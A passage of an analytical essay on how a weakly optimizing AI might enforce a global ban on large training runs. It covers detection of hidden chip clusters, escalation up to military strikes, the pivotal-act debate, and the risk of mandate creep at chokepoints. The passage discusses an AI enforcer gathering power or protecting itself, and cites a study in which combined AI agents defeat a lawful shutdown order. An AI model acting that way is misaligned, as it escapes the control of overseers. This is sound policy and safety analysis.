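The starting point may also be lower than many people thought, since Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with under 10^26 FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some used considerably less, and that AI systems doing more of the research could speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

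A satellite can probably spot a site with the roughly 25,000 H100s needed for a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, the site would need about 4,200 H100s after one year, which is below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. After three years it would need about 116, which would fit in one or two shipping containers.

Not everyone could take advantage of this immediately, because a hidden project needs the new methods as well as the chips, and companies keep many of these methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Such secrecy gives an enforcer some time. It also counts against a proposal called Plan A, which backslashN describes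 as treating new algorithms as safe to publish because the authorities would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If unmonitored clusters are already nearly large enough, publishing the algorithms would make the enforcer's search much harder.

The number of random inspections needed grows about as fast as the algorithms improve. When a run needs many sites, the number of visits is roughly proportional to 1/S, where S is the number of sites, so a sixfold drop in S means about six times as many visits. To prevent today's 10^26-level abilities, an enforcer would start with 2,649 American inspections a year. At the sixfold rate, it would need about 24,000 a year after 1.3 years and 91,000 after 2.6. Just under four years from the start, a single group of 16 chips could complete the run in about ten weeks. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it in time, inspectors would have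 to make visits at a rate of more than a million a year.

The alternative is to search more cleverly, which a weakly optimizing enforcer is bad at. With 131 illicit sites among 235,000, about one random visit in 1,800 finds one. Reliably choosing an illicit site on the first attempt would take about 11 bits of optimization. With only two illicit sites, it would take about 17 bits, and a quantilizer's upper bound on hidden harm would rise to more than 100,000 times the inspectors' average. The agent would also need enough information to rank the sites correctly.

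A mild enforcer can therefore find enough undeclared computing to enforce a limit around 10^26 FLOP, at least in a country that gives it honest records and lets it inspect sites. At 10^24 FLOP, it would need an enormous number of intrusive visits or a steady supply of tips from people and intelligence agencies. Starting early would help more than searching cleverly, because chips registered as they leave the factory don't have to be found later. Slowing algorithmic research would also help. At Rahman's restricted rate, the enforcer would have about 11 years instead of 2.6 before two small rooms of chips could produce the abilities that now take 10^26 FLOP.

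## Stopping a violator, and whether a weak system could do it

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run still has to get somebody to stop it. The operator may be a small company that complies after one letter, or a government with an army. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter violations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out a series of responses that starts with a written question and can end with an air strike.

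### From a question to an air strike

A government that suspects another member of cheating first notifies it. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation isn't good enough, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country has to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

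If the agreement's executive council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the government give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging computers remotely, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force.

The deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a training run can finish within them. An explanation followed by an inspection can take six days, and at the speeds assumed earlier, about 2,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The accuser can request an inspection straight away, but the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and 12,000 H100s would finish the run by then. The operator can then copy the finished model elsewhere, so taking away the chips no longer undoes the violation. An enforcer of this ban therefore has to pause a suspicious run before investigating it.

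How much planning each response takes depends mostly on who controls the site.

| Response | Routine when | Needs planning when |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | Always | Never |
| Inspecting the site | The host opens the door | The host refuses |
| Switching off the chips | Inspectors are present, or the chips need a licence to run | The host guards the site and its power supply |
| Cutting off new chips | All the suppliers cooperate | The violator smuggles chips or makes its own |
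| Sanctions | Officials only have to list companies and freeze accounts | Trade moves to shell companies and other countries |
| Seizing the chips | Local police have a warrant | Soldiers guard them |
| Sabotage or air strikes | Never | Always |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on two last resorts, both of which use chokepoints. Authorities can cut the power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single point, and they can halt the production of new chips because so few factories make them. Only cutting the power can stop a run on chips the violator already has, and it does so immediately. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include some kind of kill switch. A complete shutdown, which they call reliable, depends on the host's cooperation, because a government that has expelled the inspectors can put soldiers at the switch and run its own generators.

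An enforcer backed by the United States and China could do most of the routine work in the table by following a manual. But an air strike requires someone to find the hardware, keep civilians out of the way and guess how the target will retaliate. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't cover decisions like these, so a weakly optimizing system should not choose targets.

Scher and colleagues try to restrain the use of force in other ways. A government must have credible evidence, must normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, and may do only what is necessary and proportionate. It must publish the purpose of the attack, the targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or change the other country's government, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

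One clause of the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the enforcer doesn't have to prove intent, a task a mild system would do badly. But the clause also puts a company slightly over 10^24 FLOP in the same legal category as a government racing for world domination, and only the proportionality requirement protects the company from the same treatment.

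The council is a bigger problem. At first it has two members, the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree, so either can block a finding against itself. The draft also lets any member government take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval, so each country would mainly fear what the other might do on its own.

Scher and colleagues cite past efforts to stop nuclear programmes as precedents, but those efforts had mixed results. UN sanctions on Iran preceded the 2015 agreement that limited its programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and inspectors then lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. These examples show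 that governments sometimes use force against a violator, but they do not show that force brings the violator back under inspection.

### When a penalty deters

An enforcer would much rather discourage a violation than bomb one. Let C be the chance that it catches an evader in time to stop the run, L the evader's loss if that happens, and G the gain if the run succeeds. On average, trying is worth (1 − C)G − CL to the evader, and not trying is worth nothing. The evader therefore refrains when

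C × L > (1 − C) × G, or equivalently C > G/(G + L).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the break-even chance of being penalized is 10/100, or 10 percent. At that point the expected penalty (0.1 × 90) and the expected gain (0.9 × 10) are both 9.

This helps a mild enforcer, because a 10 percent chance of detection takes far fewer inspections than the 95 percent chance used in the previous section. For the run spread over two 16-chip sites in the United States, random visits would fall from about 91,000 a year to about 6,000, a fifth of the number OSHA already makes. For the run spread over 131 sites, they would fall from 2,649 to fewer than 100. Most of the savings depend on the penalty being large compared with the gain, and on the evader expecting to suffer it.

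| Situation (invented numbers) | Gain | Expected penalty if caught | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty always follows | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Penalty follows half the time | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Penalty follows one time in ten | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Success brings decisive power | 10,000 | 90 | 99% |

Governments often don't impose penalties because doing so would hurt their own countries too. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that wants zinc and can either buy it from people or steal it. The threat of sanctions deters theft only if people would lose more from the theft than from imposing the sanctions. The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose that sanctions on a large trading partner would cost $50 billion, and that each of ten small violations does $10 billion of harm. No single violation is worth punishing, so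 an evader who commits them one at a time can do $100 billion of harm without being sanctioned. Governments might well decide that a single run just above 10^24 FLOP is too small to start a trade war over.

Supporters of the ban most fear the case in the last row of the table. A government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world may accept almost any risk of punishment. Punishment can also take only so much from a country, and less from one already under heavy sanctions.

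A late penalty has a similar effect. If the enforcer catches the evader only after the run, the evader keeps the gain. In the first row, a penalty of 90 would still deter at a detection chance of just over 11 percent, because the evader compares a certain gain of 10 with a possible loss of 90. But a country that has gained decisive power can refuse the penalty. Only detection before the run ends works against such a country, and a data centre the size of Horinger would leave the enforcer only hours to detect the run.

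All these cases depend on the gain that the evader *expects*. Scher and colleagues want military action available as a last resort because some governments may wrongly think that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. A leader who expected it to kill everyone would see no gain, and wouldn't need a penalty to deter them. Convincing evidence of the danger would therefore help deter violators, although it wouldn't stop someone who wants a catastrophe.

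The enforcer can also make a violation less likely to succeed instead of making the punishment worse. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather their chips in a limited number of monitored facilities, partly because the chips would be easier for others to disable there. This raises C and mostly requires registers, inspections and switches. Raising L is harder for the enforcer because governments decide whether to impose the penalty.

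### The argument that a weak system can't do it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no weak AI could prevent others from building a dangerous one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the main passage and replies to it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at nearly all mental work. His argument goes roughly like this:

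1. A developer that builds a safe AGI hasn't solved the problem, because a less careful competitor may build an unsafe one six months or a year later.
2. Somebody therefore has to perform a pivotal act, an action strong enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI.
3. People can't do this by themselves, since other groups of about the same strength would resist.
4. The developer therefore needs an AI that can find and carry out plans beyond human ability.
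5. An AI that can do that isn't safe merely because it is weak.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts." He says that using a language model to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world.

His example of an act that would work is burning all GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. He imagines tiny machines searching for the chips all over the world. He uses the example to show roughly how much power the job requires, and doesn't recommend doing it.

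Burning GPUs attacks a chokepoint, since every large training run needs advanced chips. But it attacks the supply chain where it is most spread out, with more than 20 million chips in other people's buildings. A government could begin at TSMC's packaging lines and order companies within its borders to register or surrender the chips they already have. Yudkowsky's imaginary developer can't give such orders, so its AI needs extraordinary abilities to get past every owner, guard and army at once.

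The third step assumes that the enforcer acts alone against groups of similar strength, and this is the premise that matters for chokepoint enforcement. Given that premise, the argument is hard to fault. A mild system that picks from the ordinary actions of a private company's staff will not disarm the company's rivals, because almost nothing the staff could ordinarily do would have that effect.

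The argument fails without the premise. About 82 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States or China. If both governments wanted to enforce the ban, most violators would be companies under their jurisdiction or much weaker states. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, and that an agreement with China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. The two governments would therefore still have to stop others, but they would be far stronger than the violators.

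The argument also overlooks that power can come from authority rather than from the AI's intelligence. A clerk can deliver a court order, for example. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the actions an official with authority over a data centre might ordinarily take would get it to shut down, but only one in a billion of an outsider's would. Reliably picking an action that works takes 1 bit of optimization for the official and about 30 bits for the outsider. The data centre shuts down in both cases, but the quantilizer's ceiling on hidden harm is twice the ordinary level in the official's case and a billion times the ordinary level in the outsider's.

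### Who would do the stopping

Critch accepts that a single organisation can't safely bring about such a large change. But he thinks many organisations might do it in stages, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system" in which computers are much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company built and imposed it all, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies each built a part and installed it in their own territory.

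In an earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance when an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely, but he opposes AI companies planning to do this themselves. A company with such a plan would frighten its competitors, who might then take more risks to finish first. It would also have to hire people willing to attack other companies' property, and those people might eventually turn on their employer. Critch points out that a company doesn't need to act alone. Well before it has AGI, it could show surprising new AI abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

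These are good reasons to give the enforcer's job to governments, but they don't remove the need for force. Yudkowsky asked in reply what violence Critch would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored, and whether a world dictatorship would run the devices. He explained that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these plans are, since vague plans tend to sound gentler than they are. Scher and colleagues are at least frank about force, since they state openly in their draft that members may bomb a data centre.

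Other commenters doubted that the immune system could be automatic. A program that recognises rogue AI has to process many kinds of information, which probably makes it complicated enough to hack. One asked what would happen if a system in the United States flagged a rogue AI in China or Russia. Since the pulse device might in practice be a missile, a false alarm could start a war.

A reader of the earlier essay suggested thinking of technical and political ability as substitutes, so that a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need anyone's permission, while a ruler of the world wouldn't need the superintelligence. Any realistic plan needs some of both. On this view, a weak enforcer relies on political ability because its designers have limited its technical ability.

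The real disagreement is about where that political ability would come from. Another reader objected that people who favour pivotal acts already know the United Nations would be a better enforcer, but see no way to make it care. This reader said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch has more faith that evidence can change minds. Four years later, governments talk about superintelligence much more, but none has adopted anything like the training ban.

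### Buying the outcome

A safe, weak AI might still earn a lot of money, and money can pay for things the AI couldn't do itself. *Why can't we buy a pivotal event*, a LessWrong post, asks why power gained this way wouldn't be enough.

Buying all the chips would be one way to try to stop a violator. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of that year would cost almost $700 billion. If production kept growing at its recent rate, the buyer would have to buy about as many again within nine months, and its own orders would raise prices and encourage new manufacturers. A government that wanted its chips for a secret project wouldn't sell them at any price.

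Money would work better if it made cooperation cheaper. It could pay for tracking equipment, rewards for whistleblowers, or compensation for companies that give up chips. But governments could already afford most of this. The enforcement unit at the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for an extra $179 million, less than 3 percent of the estimated cost of the Horinger data centre. The unit needs Congress to approve the spending, and a rich AI company could only lobby for that.

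A company rich enough to change the policy of several major powers would alarm people for the reasons Critch gives, even if its AI never searched hard for a plan. The proposal therefore shows that a company with a weakly optimizing AI could have great power, but not that it could use that power without resistance from governments.

### What would be left for the AI to do

If the United States and China agreed to enforce the ban, people could start enforcing it straight away. Officials can count chips, switch off data centres and send police to seize hardware, and the two countries' armed forces can handle whatever they can't. Scher and colleagues think their draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, and it doesn't depend on an AI enforcer.

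This is a strong reply to anyone who offers a weak AI enforcer as a counterexample to Yudkowsky, whose claim was about acts that people can't perform until they have AI. The weak AI can't make states agree, and states that already agree don't need it to make the act possible. The case for using it therefore has to rest on more modest grounds.

Cost is one of them, though it matters less for large sites. At an assumed $200,000 each, the 1,000 or so resident inspectors needed for 100 data centres would cost $200 million a year, a very small expense for the owners. Software would save much more on repetitive, high-volume work, such as checking the locations of 460,000 chips every quarter or comparing millions of meter readings. People would still have to make the random inspections, because software can't visit a warehouse.

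Consistency may be worth more. Scher and colleagues expect the ban might have to last decades, during which governments will change, budgets will shrink and officials will lose interest. An AI could start the same procedure after every violation, including one by an ally in an election year. If evaders had expected a penalty half the time and now expected it every time, the break-even chance of detection in the earlier example would fall from 18 percent to 10 percent. Evaders would also find it harder to get away with a series of violations that are each too small to bother with.

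But only some responses should be automatic. If one of 1,000 registered sites is cheating, an alarm that always catches the cheat but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sites will flag about 11 sites, ten of them innocent. Pausing work at all 11 for an afternoon while people check is acceptable. Imposing sanctions on all 11 operators would be unjust, and bombing them would be far worse. The AI could therefore pause chips, withhold new licences and call for an inspection, all of which people can reverse, and leave sanctions and force to governments. Evaders would then expect the mild responses every time, but the severe ones would remain as uncertain as before.

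The argument that an AI would be impartial is weaker. American and Chinese officials will suspect each other's inspectors, and an AI that both sides have examined might be easier to trust. Each country could run its own copy on the same evidence and investigate whenever the two copies disagreed. However, both copies could be wrong in the same way, especially if they learned from inspectors who favoured one side, and neither could detect tampering that affected all the evidence. The AI's finding would also go to a council where either country has a veto.

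These advantages might help the two powers reach an agreement, since each would have less reason to fear that the other was cheating. They would probably make a real difference against companies and smaller states, but they would not be enough if the United States or China decided to leave. The draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters in that time. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have strong reason to keep them. The enforcer would then face an opponent about as strong as the remaining coalition, which is the situation Yudkowsky described. The other power would have to choose between letting the run go ahead and attacking a nuclear-armed state.

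## Whether the enforcer's mandate can stay narrow

An enforcer that counts chips, checks registered sites and pauses suspicious runs starts with a narrow mandate. Keeping it narrow is harder, because both its permitted acts and their purposes can expand. When evaders find a way around the rule, the enforcer has to watch more places. Governments discover that control over chips is useful in other disputes. The enforcer also has a reason to gather power if it has to protect its own ability to enforce.

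### When the rule leaks

American chip controls have already grown in this way, from shipments of chips to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting by the end of 2027 and another 7 percent from smuggling. The November 2026 rule therefore covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports. Officials who license shipments now also have to find out who is renting computers abroad.

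Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that evaders will get around any single point of control, and recommends adding layers, including limits on which queries people can put to AI models and how many. An enforcer that began by counting chips would have to read people's queries to enforce these limits.

Scher and colleagues' draft of the training ban leaves room for similar growth. If refusing to sell chips to non-members weren't enough, members could also stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. The mandate would grow further if a finished model could do catastrophic harm or automate AI research, because the enforcer would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues expect controlling use to be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously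 capable enough for this to matter. That judgement soon became outdated, and a limit on training would miss any progress that comes from AI systems doing more of the research.

### Banning research

A limit on training compute also leaves people free to improve algorithms. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research instead, although they call this "normally a bad idea". Their draft covers four kinds of work:

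- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training at scattered sites or getting around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Their reasons include the risk of sudden leaps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Someone might also develop a completely different approach to AI that needs very few chips.

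Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. A new international office would divide restricted research into monitored and prohibited work. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. The office could also redraw these boundaries, and Scher and colleagues already mention brain-inspired AI as a possible addition.

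None of this research has a physical chokepoint. Nearly all AI chips pass through one company's packaging lines, but a better algorithm can come from anyone with the right training. Every capable researcher is therefore a separate route that the minimum cut has to block. Scher and colleagues hope to manage this because few people have the most important skills. The table uses their estimates and assumes that officials interview everyone once a year, over 250 working days.

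| Group | People | Interviews per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 | 20 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 4,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions, perhaps tens of millions | 40,000 for every 10 million people |

American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to build AI. Each government would punish violations and give researchers a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a gentler precedent. It kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

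This might work for the first group in the table. It already looks unpleasant for the second, because if interviewers wrongly suspect 1 percent of 70,000 people, that is 700 innocent researchers every year. Scher and colleagues also admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

Nuclear secrecy is an imperfect model for these bans. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. But a person who learns how to make a weapon still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build one. In AI, a leak can remove the need for the scarce material. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains a finished model can skip the expensive training. A leaked training method would have a similar but smaller effect.

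The ban therefore has to expand to cover either research or ever smaller groups of chips. A mild AI could keep counting chips in either case, but it shouldn't decide whether a mathematician's paper "materially advances" superintelligence, because that takes judgement that a checklist can't replace.

### Who moves the limit

The limits also need revising. Under the draft, the director of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Larger revisions need an amendment, which both countries must also approve, and other members can only make recommendations. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their limits at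 least once a year, because a limit can become too strict as well as too loose.

An outside vote stops the enforcer from rewriting its own rule, but it can fail in two opposite ways. If China blocks a justified reduction, the old limit returns after a month, even if it has become dangerous. The emergency clause also does not prevent the director from issuing the same order again on day 31, which would make the vote less important unless one of the two powers used its veto.

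Choosing the new number could be fairly mechanical. For example, the limit could automatically fall to a third of its value every year, from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. By then it would be four times too high if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls sixfold a year, and four times too low if it falls only 1.5-fold. The formula requires no search, but it doesn't account for another algorithmic advance like the transformer.

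The draft lets the technical body test models that developers train legally, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and use the results to adjust the limits. A mild system could help by running the same tests every year and comparing the scores. But the tested models may use only approved techniques, so the tests would miss secret improvements.

The difficult part is predicting which substitute evaders will find next, which Congress did too slowly in the methamphetamine case. People could do this with help from much stronger AI systems that have no authority, and give the enforcer only the new limit. That keeps the enforcer simple but gives whoever sets the limit a lot of power. If the limit were low enough, a chip inspectorate would end up regulating home computers, even with the same list of duties.

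### Using a chokepoint for something else

Even if nobody evaded the rule, whoever controls the chokepoint could use that control for other purposes. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why governments do this. Global networks tend to run through a few central hubs, and a government with authority over a hub gains power over everyone who depends on it.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways to use that power. A government can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut its adversaries off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the theory on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*,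 defines the phenomenon by the bargaining advantage it gives a government over others in the network.

An enforcer of the training ban would have both powers by design. Its register would list the location of every large group of chips, and it could cut any of them off through its licences. The draft also requires the United States and China to agree before one member can sell chipmaking machines to another. They are supposed to consider only the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the agreement. But the other members can't outvote a refusal by either country, so China could block a Dutch sale to Japan because of a dispute over fishing. Sales of finished chips would be harder to block this way, since the draft presumes approval for sales between members.

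### Banks and their lawful customers

Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department ran from 2013 to 2017, shows how pressure on a chokepoint can reach people who have broken no law. Prosecutors wanted to stop fraud by going after the banks and payment companies that handled fraudsters' money. The same approach had worked against spammers, but in those cases each complaint concerned a test purchase of a particular fake product. The pressure in Operation Choke Point became associated with a list of "high-risk" types of business. According to American Banker, the list included payday lenders (who make small, expensive, short-term loans), debt consolidation firms and pornography businesses, all of which can operate legally.

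The list came from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) concluded that the FDIC had targeted legal industries and meant its list to influence banks' decisions. FDIC policymakers had discussed how to ensure that bankers saw the list and would "get the message". Some senior officials personally opposed payday lending and tried to use bank supervision to prohibit it. The committee also found that the list in the Justice Department's subpoenas came from the FDIC's list.

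Thirty-five members of Congress asked the FDIC's Office of Inspector General to investigate the agency's role in Operation Choke Point. The office published its report, *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), about 11 months later. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Role ‘Inconsequential’ to Operation Choke Point* (2015) says the report found the agency's role inconsequential, but adds that some officials had not always followed the agency's written policy.

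These findings conflict less than they seem to. The inspector general judged how much the FDIC had contributed to the Justice Department's operation, while the committee mostly described how FDIC officials used their own influence over banks. The committee's Republican majority was investigating a Democratic administration, which is a reason for some caution about its tone, but both reviews found officials going beyond their written instructions. The FDIC's list also came to serve a purpose it wasn't written for. American Banker noted that the FDIC had published it about two years before the operation began, and that people associated the two because the Justice Department had put the list in a slide presentation.

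The banks' reaction makes financial sense. Suppose a payday lender earns a bank $20,000 a year, and an investigation would cost the bank $1 million. The bank should close the account if it thinks the yearly chance of an investigation is above 2 percent. If it can't cheaply tell honest lenders from fraudulent ones, it will close all their accounts.

The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, and in January 2015 it told banks to judge customers individually instead of rejecting whole categories. That September, a judge let the payday lenders' association continue a lawsuit over the pressure on banks, The Green Sheet reported. The inspector general advised the FDIC's leaders to keep repeating the revised policies until they became part of the agency's culture, which suggests that a written policy wasn't enough (Bolar, 2015, *Inspector General Report Finds Agency’s Role in Choke Point ‘Limited’*).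 The operation also achieved little in court, since the Justice Department had accused only one bank after nearly two years.

Weak optimization would not have prevented any of this. Ordinary officials and bankers did the damage through unremarkable decisions, and an AI that imitates such people would make the same ones. If an enforcer told a cloud company that university AI groups were "high-risk", the company would react much as the banks did.

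### Chip licences in trade talks

Governments have also used control over chips in negotiations. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration dropped its ban on H20 exports after three months. The administration later set a 25 percent fee on H200 sales, which does not make a dangerous export safer. Chatham House criticises both this administration and the previous one for treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with.

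By November 2026 the chip rules and the trade truce between the United States and China were hard to separate. The Commerce Department announced its new rule the week of President Trump's visit to China, while American officials prepared for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) accused US officials of stretching the definition of national security.

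China also has a chokepoint, since it produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and some other minerals to the United States in retaliation for new chip controls, and a year later it suspended the ban as part of the truce. China extended the suspension three days before it was due to end on 27 November 2026. The Straits Times explains that China could have retaliated against the new rule by letting the suspension expire, and a Chinese scholar told the newspaper that Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch".

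A licence that governments can bargain over may also help violators. A country caught training a forbidden model could offer to buy aircraft or lift a mineral ban in exchange for leniency. Bargaining also weakens the chokepoint over time, because it gives every country under pressure another reason to build its own chips. Farrell and Newman call for more attention to this kind of overuse and to how targeted states respond.

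### An enforcer that protects itself

In all these cases people widened the mandate. An enforcer might also widen its own mandate if its duties gave it a reason to. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, for example, describes a superintelligent peacekeeper whose duty to block or audit rivals would hold back everyone else's AI, so it keeps improving itself to raise the level of ability it can safely allow. Improvement takes resources, which the essay suggests it could earn by taking part in the world economy. Its duty to resist unauthorised changes presumably means watching the people who might attempt them.

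Each step is sensible, and none requires a badly chosen goal. Together, they make the enforcer's size depend on the size of other systems. Suppose the enforcer needs twice as much computing power as the next strongest system. If that system grows from 1 percent to 10 percent of the world's computing power, the enforcer must grow from 2 percent to 20 percent.

A training ban removes the main reason for this growth. The watchman has to improve because it lets others improve, whereas an enforcer that stops every training run above a fixed limit doesn't have to stay ahead of anyone. This advantage lasts only as long as the limit keeps stronger systems from appearing. Once better algorithms allow such systems to be trained below the limit, the enforcer's owners will want it to catch up.

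Weak optimization would help against sudden power grabs. Inspectors almost never take over a cloud company's network, so a quantilizer that imitates them almost never would either. Weak optimization would help much less against slow growth of the enforcer's mandate, because agencies normally ask for more. The head of the American export enforcement unit asked Congress, with good reason, to more than double his budget and staff. If inspectors ask for more authority in one decision out of 20, and such requests improve the enforcer's score, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 could ask in one out of five, so somebody else has to be willing to refuse.

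Leaving self-protection out of the enforcer's duties would be safer. If someone switched the enforcer off, people would investigate, and chips with short licences would stop working until it was running again. An evader would therefore gain little by attacking it, but a saboteur might still do so, since one attack could shut down many data centres.

### Limits on the enforcer, and how they fail

The simplest way to confine an enforcer is to give it a closed list of permitted acts. In a quantilizer, designers can do this by removing every other act from the base distribution. But such lists rarely stay closed. In the draft agreement, the methods for checking chips and research "may include, but are not limited to" the ones it names, because Scher and colleagues expect unforeseen developments to make some of them ineffective. A closed list can also allow too much, since ten customs holds, each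 permitted, can add up to a blockade.

If detection and force belong to separate bodies, neither body can do much alone. The night-watchman essay suggests dividing the work among three AI systems: one decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within the watchman's authority, and the third carries it out. The draft leaves most detection to its technical body and to national intelligence agencies, and force to governments. But information crosses such boundaries easily, as the FDIC's list did. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, unfiltered, so each would have both the location of the other's registered chips and the means to bomb them.

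Separate AI systems may also be less of a safeguard than they appear. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) studied a hypothetical computing system run by five AI agents, each with its own permissions, after civilian authorities had lawfully ordered a workload to stop. From the normal starting state, no single agent could defeat the order, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could do so using only authorised actions, without needing to conspire or want that result.

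Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented design and ran no experiments, so nobody knows how common the problem would be in practice. Their result does show that approving each agent separately isn't enough. Reviewers also have to check what the agents' permissions allow in combination, including when an enforcer has separate systems for licensing, inspection and shutdown.

Another proposal is to require several keyholders to approve an action. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that take more than one authorised person to open. Suppose each of five keyholders independently makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time.

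| Approvals needed | Chance that a justified action goes ahead | Chance that an abusive action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three approvals works well if the keyholders are independent. If three of them are allies who vote together, they act as one keyholder, and abusive actions go ahead 10 percent of the time. Sastry and colleagues warn that a system meant to spread power can also concentrate it in anyone who holds a veto, as both members of the draft's council do. Keyholders would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, which could expose a company's secrets.

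A power with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. Expiry dates suit small emergency powers, such as the director's 30-day changes. Scher and colleagues give the agreement itself an unlimited duration, which seems wise because evaders could prepare for a known end date. Whoever has to agree to a renewal can also ask for something in return, as the gallium deadline illustrates. And if people get used to renewing a power without discussion, the expiry date no longer limits that power.

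Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for any system that controls computing:

1. Leave small-scale computing and non-AI chips alone.
2. Protect privacy, for example with technology that tells a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules.
3. Impose controls in advance only where the harm would be too great to compensate for afterwards.
4. Review the controlled technologies and the limits at least once a year.
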